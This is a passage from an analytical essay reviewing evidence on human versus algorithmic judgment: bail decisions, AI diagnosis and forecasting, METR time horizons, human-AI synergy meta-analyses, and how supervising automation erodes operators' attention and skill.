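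Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge who simply preferred to release more people would look like a bad predictor. They also needed to know how often defendants below a given risk score would have misbehaved if all of them had been released, which they estimated by extrapolating across judges. Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 8% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 9%. Extending a straight line through those points gives 10% for a judge who released everyone. The results depend on this extrapolation being roughly right, although the researchers found much the same with other methods of extrapolating.

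The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

Good and bad judges were alike in age, politics and experience, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. The good judges did better than their imitation, so whatever else they noticed was helping them, while the bad judges did worse than theirs, the same result Goldberg found.

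The bad judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they started jailing more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race than the good judges did, while the good judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The good judges' factors are plausible broken legs. For example, a man who can't afford the bus may miss his court date whatever his record.

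The survey and the comparisons of behaviour are suggestive rather than conclusive, as Angelova and colleagues say. Hardly anything on a judge's CV predicts skill, so a court that wanted to use the finding would have to measure each judge's performance rather than rely on hiring.

Judges also have reasons for following or ignoring advice that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that it makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just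 before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. So a judge's decision to follow or override a recommendation doesn't always show whether the judge thinks they have information the algorithm lacks.

### Language models and diagnosis

The algorithms that beat judges use a few recorded facts. Language models can work from a whole case history, which takes away one of the clinician's traditional advantages. These are the main results from 2025 on real patients:

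| Study | Cases | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 302 published case reports, chosen for difficulty | 34% unaided, 44% with a search engine | 52% | 59% |
| Nori and colleagues | 304 published cases, revealed step by step | 20% | Not tested | 80% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Emergency records from a Boston hospital, at triage | About half, for each of two doctors | Not tested | About two thirds |
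| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi | The baseline | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Not tested |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. McDuff and colleagues at Google counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten, while Nori and colleagues at Microsoft required a single final diagnosis after the doctor or the machine had asked questions and ordered tests.

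The Microsoft result got the most attention, but it is the least fair comparison of the four. The doctors were generalists who were not allowed to consult books, colleagues or search engines. The cases came from a journal that publishes them because they are baffling, and a family doctor would normally refer such a patient to someone else. The study shows that a machine can diagnose cases that a generalist working from memory gets wrong, but it does not show that the machine makes fewer mistakes in ordinary general practice.

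The Boston comparison is better evidence on the argument's first premise because the patients were an ordinary mix and the model and the doctors read the same unedited records. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, and it narrowed by the time patients were admitted. But the doctors were giving second opinions from the record without seeing the patients, and someone else had already decided what to write down.

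In Nairobi, the model ran in the background during real consultations and warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found fewer errors in both diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the model. The company that runs the clinics carried out the study with OpenAI, which made the model. The study did not test the model deciding alone. All the models discussed here are now old, so their figures are more likely to understate than overstate how well current models perform.

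### Thirty ventures

Forecasting how a business will do is a cleaner test than diagnosis in one respect, because the outcome doesn't exist yet and no model can have read it during training. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a working paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 American technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter in autumn 2025, all launched after the models' training had ended. The task was to predict which would raise the most. They registered every forecast before the results came in.

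The models and the people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every one of the 30 projects with every other, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Together, 346 managers covered the same comparisons, making three each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training sorted all 30 projects on paper, without technology, while being filmed.

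The main measure is the rank correlation between forecast and result, where 1 is the right order and zero is no better than shuffling. The last column gives the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks, as a share of what the true top five raised:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
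| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, so adding the human forecast to the machine's lowered its accuracy.

The paper has limits, some of which Csaszar and colleagues discuss. Thirty projects is a small sample. The gap between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold for significance, although the gap with the managers is much clearer. A repeat on 26 new projects included no people. The models' rankings in the two tests correlated only moderately (0.54), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 family stayed near the top.

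Picking the best performer afterwards also overstates the machines' advantage, because there were about 20 models and only three investors. The average model scored 0.51, not far above the best investor. A firm choosing a model in advance might easily have chosen a worse one, since the Claude models did well on most standard tests but came near the bottom of the models here.

The human side was also weaker than it could have been. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which left out the photographs and the running total of pledges that a real backer sees. The consent form told managers that accuracy meant closeness to "the collective wisdom of the crowd", and rewarding that is a poor way to get people to say what they actually think. None of the participants had a record of good forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test on questions about future events, included people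 who did. Its score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. "Superforecasters", chosen for their past accuracy, scored 0.096, the best model 0.122 and the general public 0.121. The models were from 2024, so the result is a better guide to how much the choice of human matters than to how people and models would compare today.

I still expect the basic finding to hold for tasks of this type, where someone ranks many short written proposals by how the public will respond. We can learn much less from it about an acquisition, where the outcome depends partly on what the buyer does next.

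### Right half the time

Diagnosing from a record or choosing between two ventures takes a person minutes, but much office work takes hours or days and includes many places to go wrong. To assess AI on longer work, METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon. Task length here means the time a skilled person takes, and the model may finish much sooner.

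In 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks of that length about half the time. Its 80% horizon was about three hours, which is closer to the length of task that someone could rely on it to complete.

Even an 80% success rate is low for most jobs. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. If we take 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% as two points on that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of a little over an hour, and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. This is my own extrapolation and shouldn't be relied on, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and a few badly written tasks could distort the results for short tasks. But it gives an idea of how quickly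 the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

If the machine were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours. The measured 80% horizon is three hours, which suggests that the machine fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length. A designer therefore can't make the work safe just by dividing it into shorter tasks.

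How reliable a machine must be for a job depends largely on whether anyone can tell when it has failed. When tests can show whether a program works, a machine that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of producing at least one working version in three independent attempts, and running the tests will identify it. Legal opinions have no such test, so someone who knows enough law would have to choose among the three attempts.

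A time horizon also does not show whether the machine is more or less reliable than a person. METR calls a task three hours long if the people who completed it took three hours, but others may have tried it and failed. To compare the machine's reliability with people's, we would also need to know how often people failed.

### What a score leaves out

In every test in this section, somebody had already decided what to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail algorithm can rank defendants by risk, and a city could have used it to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. Better prediction can't settle which of these the city should want, or how many defendants should be in jail. With the ventures, the choice of goal changes who did well. By rank correlation, the managers did very badly and the best investor did much better. But an investor with money for five projects would have done far better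 with the managers' picks, because the managers recognised the few projects that raised nearly all the money, and their mistakes were in ranking the rest.

The tests also supply the facts of each case, so they don't measure how well a model can gather those facts, which is the first half of a doctor's job. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten medical scenarios written by doctors, and the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, randomly assigned to four groups. People in three of the groups described the problem to one of the models in their own words. They named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out details the model needed. They did no better than the fourth group, a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

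The recorded outcome is often a stand-in for something harder to measure, as when arrests are used to measure crime or Kickstarter pledges to measure a company's success. In Nairobi the clinicians made fewer errors, but their patients were not measurably more likely to say that they felt better. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It accurately predicted how much each patient would cost, for black and white patients alike. But hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Ranking people by illness instead of cost would have raised the black share of those chosen automatically from 18% to 47%.

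## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

When a machine is more reliable than a person, a designer should check whether keeping both improves decisions. Each may catch the other's mistakes, but the pair can still do worse than the machine alone. In Google's diagnosis study, doctors with the language model did much better than doctors without it, but worse than the model alone.

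Synergy means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Researchers use the term augmentation when the pair is more accurate than the unaided person. Much of the favorable evidence on AI assistance concerns augmentation. The MASAI breast-screening trial and the study of Nairobi clinics compared people who had a machine with people who didn't, and neither tested the machine by itself. If the law requires a person to decide, augmentation is the right measure. But a designer who is free to give the machine the whole task needs to know whether there is synergy, because without it the person adds nothing to accuracy and may reduce it.

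### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total. The meta-analysis puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

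| | Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Overall, a person and a machine together do slightly worse than the better of the two alone, and the loss is unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gain on tasks that involve creating content, such as writing or making images, could be due to chance, but the difference between those tasks and decision tasks probably isn't.

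The average is a poor guide to any particular task. The pair beat the better of the two in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured the accuracy of decisions, although TechTarget's *Humans and AI* quotes Vaccaro as calling such synergy "surprisingly rare". Some of those leads must be due to chance, but synergy seems better described as unreliable than as rare.

Whether the pair beats its better member depends greatly on whether the person or the machine is stronger. Cabrera and colleagues tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate machine. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust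 themselves and when to trust the machine.

The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, which may also explain part of the pattern. A bird expert who ignores the machine still scores 81%, so she matches the better of the two unless she takes bad advice, whereas someone who is poor at spotting fake reviews can match the machine only by deferring to it every time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need more experiments in which the machine makes the final decision.

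Comparing the pair with the better of the two also assumes that the designer knows which is better. The pair's advantage over the worse of the two was very large, at 1.14. If nobody has measured either performer, using both is a reasonable hedge.

Results seemed to improve from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, but generative AI has not continued the trend so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. Pairs again did better than unaided people (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or machine alone (−0.35). In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave doctors GPT-4. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the doctors' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

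The same three researchers did both analyses, so the second isn't an independent replication. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the second analysis. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures in 30 papers, but the researchers describe their own checks as small. The analysis covers 420 papers, but only 54 experiments tested the machine alone. Without eight outliers among those experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

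### When a checker helps

Suppose that a machine makes each decision and a person checks it and can replace it. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final errors are the ones she misses plus the ones she adds:

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if she corrects more than she spoils, so that ec > (1 − e)w, or

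c/w > (1 − e)/e

Suppose a checker corrects half of a machine's errors and spoils 4% of its correct outputs. If the machine errs 10% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions she corrects 50 of its 100 errors and spoils 36 of its 900 correct outputs. That leaves 86 errors, so the error rate falls to 8.6%. If the machine errs 1% of the time, she corrects five of its ten errors but spoils about 40 of its 990 correct outputs, and the error rate rises to about 4.5%. Her checking leaves the error rate unchanged when the machine errs 7.4% of the time. To lower the 1% error rate while still correcting half the errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

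For the pair to beat the machine alone, more than half of the person's overrides have to be right, as in broken-leg cases. This gets harder as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake.

The inequality treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If a missed machine error does more than eight times as much harm as a wrong override, this checker is worth having even with the 1% machine. When a bank clerk wrongly holds up a payment, someone has to make a phone call, but a customer may lose her savings to a fraud he misses. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue for keeping people where they can prevent rare but very harmful errors. A designer should also measure c and w with the actual machine, since a person who checked a bad machine carefully may check a good one less carefully.

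### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what synergy requires without assuming anything about how people think. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the machine agreed, the pair can gain or lose only where they disagree. There is then synergy exactly when two conditions hold. First, when the final decision sides with the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right. Second, when it sides with the machine against the person, the person is wrong more often than right. If the machine is also the stronger performer, only the first condition needs checking, because the second follows from it.

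People sometimes reject an answer that they and the machine agreed on. If they do this more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong, the pair must gain enough from settling disagreements well to make up for the loss. This applies to the comparisons with the machine and with the person, since the pair has to beat both.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the machine's answer, and made a final decision. The last four columns of this table apply the override inequality to their counts:

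| Study | Person | Machine | Together | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs overridden (w) | c/w | c/w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs (simulated AI) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Knee scans (simulated) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Bleeding risk on video (simulated) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions (simulated) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
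| Ulcerative colitis (simulated) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The machine got 588 of the 840 decisions on ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) right. The clinicians' final answer was right in 72 of the 252 cases the machine got wrong, but wrong in 102 of the cases it got right. The pair therefore got 588 + 72 − 102 = 558 right, 30 fewer than the machine alone. On the X-rays, the machine got 224 of 288 decisions right. The clinicians corrected 55 of its 64 errors and replaced 25 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so the pair got 254 right, 30 more than the machine alone.

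Clinicians and the machine together beat the better of the two in three of the seven studies. On their own, the clinicians were more accurate than the machine in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

The large gain on X-rays should be treated with some caution. Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would give 84 decisions rather than 288. The ECG counts are also twice what the stated numbers of readers and recordings would give. The description must leave something out, and 12 images are too few to represent the X-rays an orthopaedist sees. In five of the studies the AI was simulated, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real product, and a clinician's chance of spotting a mistake depends on what kind it is. Both studies with real AI found synergy, but only one of the five with simulated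 AI did. With only two studies of real AI, this difference could be coincidence, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the four studies that found no synergy.

In all four failures, clinicians did worse than the machine mostly because they stuck to their own wrong answers. They rejected correct advice at least five times as often as they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. For example, ECG readers who were wrong when the machine was right changed to the right answer in only 71 of 173 cases, while those who were right when the machine was wrong kept their answer in 71 of 83. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they point away from the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Deferring too readily to machines is also a real problem, which the next section covers.

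### Shared information

Even people who use advice well gain little from a machine that has only the information they already have. The breast-screening figures hinted at this, since Google's software and the first reader together flagged fewer cancers than we would expect if their errors were independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, MIT, 2026) models this by giving the person and the machine each a set of clues. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has.

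Suppose a person and a machine are each right 76% of the time, and somebody combines their evidence in the best possible way. By the model's formulas, the combined judgment will be right 84% of the time if they have no clues in common, 79% if they share half of their clues, and just under 77% if they share nine tenths.

People may also combine evidence badly, for example through correlation neglect, which means counting shared information twice as if it were new. A doctor might have three clues that a bone is intact and two equally strong clues that it is broken, so she rightly leans towards "intact". A program that has detected only the two clues for a break then reports that the bone is broken. If she treats the report as new evidence, she counts four clues for a break against three and changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new.

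In the model, a person who allows for the overlap and gives the machine its proper weight never does worse than either performer alone. For someone who trusts the machine fully but ignores the overlap, synergy depends on how much evidence the machine has compared with the person:

| Overlap | Person better alone | Synergy | Machine better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Up to 1.62 times the person's evidence | Above 1.62 times |
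| 90% | Below 0.80 times | 0.80 to 1.07 times | Above 1.07 times |

With a 90% overlap, the person and the machine have to be almost equally well informed for the pair to beat the better of the two. Advice from a weak machine does harm, so the designer should not show it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had reached the same conclusion earlier in the year. The model also implies that some distrust can be useful, because a person who gives the machine less weight than it deserves also gives less weight to any information she is counting twice.

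The evidence that people double-count the information they share with AI is much weaker than the theory. Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which carries MIT's announcement, leads with this problem. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to an existing experiment in which participants recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from one of two language models and could revise their own. But the data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, and the main problem was that people gave the models' information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

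Even so, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People with GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. People with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, which is too close to tell apart. Both models are old, and people would probably add less to a stronger one.

The experiment was poorly suited to detecting double-counting because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. A radiologist and a program that examine the same scan presumably overlap far more. Kong and colleagues suggest trying the model in radiology, but nobody has yet fitted it to a case like that.

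### Can better interfaces and training create synergy?

The usual reply to these results is that they reflect badly designed partnerships. Most experiments showed people a recommendation and let them decide, so the failures may be weak evidence of what a well-designed system could do. Vaccaro and colleagues take this view themselves. It is plausible, but the evidence for it differs from one design improvement to another.

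Researchers have often tried to improve joint performance by explaining the machine's answer or showing how confident it is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to synergy. Pairs scored 0.25 below the better performer with explanations and 0.21 below without them. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but that result concerns augmentation, not synergy.

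Another proposal is to correct how much people trust the machine. Kong and colleagues simulated this for cases where the person and the model disagreed. They replaced the person's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the model's record on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real people. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below the model alone. For Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people, who, unlike the rule, could read the model's answer and judge whether it made sense. So telling people to trust a machine more recovers some of the lost accuracy when the machine is strong, but it doesn't make the pair better than the machine alone. With a weaker machine, it can override people's useful judgement.

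Training would have to improve that judgement. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by Peng and colleagues that no rule can generally achieve synergy if it uses only each performer's overall accuracy. Somebody has to recognise which individual answers are wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore recommend showing users examples of the machine's errors and letting them practise on simulated disagreements. This makes sense, but they didn't test it. They also recommend having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. People already did this in all seven of their studies and in the experiment with GPT-4o, and in most of these they stuck to their first answers. Committing first protects people from copying the machine, but it may also make them reluctant to change their minds.

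The most promising results come from giving the person and the machine different parts of the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work came closer to synergy or achieved it more often than pairs that didn't. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard the result as a lead that needs further study.

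Individual experiments show how a combination can beat the better of the two or fall short. Lee and colleagues asked physical therapists to tell a machine which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the machine then made the assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the machine alone 87% and the combination 93%. The therapists supplied information that the machine lacked, and they could not overrule it when it was right. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, the machine took over the part of the job that people did better. It drafted summaries of online posts, and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the machine's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

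## What happens to people who supervise a machine that is usually right

Most experiments on people working with machines are too short to show how people change over months of such work. A driver whose car steers itself on every commute may stop watching the road, and a doctor who always reads scans with software may get worse at reading them without it. The substitution assumption, the third premise of the argument for choosing the better performer, rules out such changes. But someone usually has to supervise the machine, which is a new job that people may do badly even if they did the old one well.

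### Bainbridge's argument

In 1951, Fitts and colleagues urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over if one broke down. They wrote that an air traffic controller can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless he understands the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They also expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

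*Ironies of Automation*, a classic 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and gains the new tasks of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for years may be little better than a beginner when he has to run it by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them manually, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. In manual plants, operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes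 before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The designer therefore adds an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. And if the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision, only judge whether it looks acceptable.

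Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. The crash of Air France 447 in 2009 closely fits her argument. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

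A supervised machine isn't necessarily worse than a person, but a designer can't predict accidents from the machine's failure rate alone. Suppose a machine fails ten times in 10,000 hours and its supervisor recovers from eight of the failures, leaving two accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to two. If the supervisor still recovers from 80% of them, there will be 0.4 accidents on average. If he is now so out of practice that he recovers from only 10%, there will be 1.8, almost as many as before.

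### Whether to stop asking who does what

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, drew the more radical conclusion that, because automation changes people's work, designers should ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what. For example, a car maker that automates steering to get rid of human steering errors may find that drivers make new errors, such as not noticing that the automation has switched itself off.

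Lintern, another human factors researcher, replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question. Before a car leaves the factory, somebody has to decide whether the driver or the computer works the brakes, and advice to make the two cooperate doesn't settle that. Sheridan, who helped devise the levels of automation, also complained that nobody had yet defined such cooperation in useful terms.

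The reply is right that designers have to assign tasks, but that doesn't justify the substitution assumption. A designer can assign tasks without it by comparing a driver who steers with a driver who watches a computer steer, including the moments when the computer fails, rather than comparing the driver's steering with the computer's. How much the two comparisons differ depends on how much people lose by supervising, which researchers have measured in several ways.

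### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. Norman Mackworth studied this using a blank clock face with one hand that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps instead, and the person watching had to press a key. In a two-hour session, people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline.

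Later researchers found that part of this decline is a change in threshold, in the signal detection sense. People who see few signals come to expect few, so they demand more evidence before they respond. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found this effect when they asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Some of those misses were hasty key presses, which people in a later experiment by Fleck and Mitroff corrected when they had the chance. Even so, the result suggests that supervisors will miss a larger share of a machine's errors as it becomes more reliable, because those errors become rarer.

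Supervisors also have other things to do. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do except watch the system, they caught nearly all the failures. Neglecting a machine that has worked well so far is a fairly sensible way to use limited attention, and probably shouldn't be treated simply as laziness.

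### Taking over a car

Cars that drive themselves only some of the time have prompted much research on takeover, in which a person resumes a task from a machine. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h covers more than 80 metres. By comparison, someone who is already driving takes only about 1.5 seconds to brake when surprised. The means in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

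The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design, because the drivers who are slow to take over are the ones who crash. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over in their own time, some needed two seconds and others 26. Drivers also take longer to regain steady control than to reach for the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

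In most of these experiments the car signalled the driver to take over. A car can do this when it detects that it has reached its limits, but it can't warn of an obstacle it has failed to detect. The driver then has to notice the failure as well as respond to it.

### Better on ordinary days, worse when the machine fails

If supervising a machine has these effects, more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the machine took over more of the task, routine performance clearly improved and people's workload tended to fall, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the machine failed. These losses were most likely once the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. A navigation app does this when it chooses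 a road for the driver instead of only showing how long each one will take.

Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by whether the effects were statistically significant, so their result shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The trade-off may not hold everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and didn't find it. Professionals who work in crews and train regularly may be better protected from it than the people in most laboratory experiments.

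Where the trade-off does exist, the right amount of automation depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm each failure does. A spelling checker that makes its users slightly worse at spelling is still worth having. An autopilot that is excellent for years is not worth having if its crews lose the ability to fly without it and that loss causes more crashes than the autopilot prevents.

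### Losing the skill

The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using software to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

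Critics pointed out that nobody had assigned patients to the two periods at random. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with the software, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have lost more skill in three months than the software could make up for, but it seems likelier that the patients or working conditions had changed too, which doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully out of habit, which would be easier to reverse.

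Airline pilots provide better evidence about which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their instrument scanning and hand flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks normally handled by the automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising an instrument failure. If this is true of other jobs, supervisors who practise only the physical part of the work will neglect the skills they are most likely to lose.

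### Following a machine that is wrong

Even alert, skilled supervisors can follow a machine too readily. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Skitka and colleagues (1999) demonstrated it with students in a simulated cockpit. Without a computer aid, students responded correctly to 97% of certain events that their gauges showed. With an aid that did not display those events, they responded to 59%. When the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

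Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In most of the clinical studies on synergy, clinicians made the opposite mistake and kept their own wrong answers. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals to the European Union's AI law, attributes this kind of mistake to confirmation bias, which leads clinicians to accept the machine's conclusion when it fits their first impression and dismiss it when it doesn't. The order may matter, because the clinicians in those studies answered before they saw the machine's answer, while the radiologists saw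 the machine's answer first. Telling people to change how much they trust machines therefore risks making one mistake worse while correcting the other.

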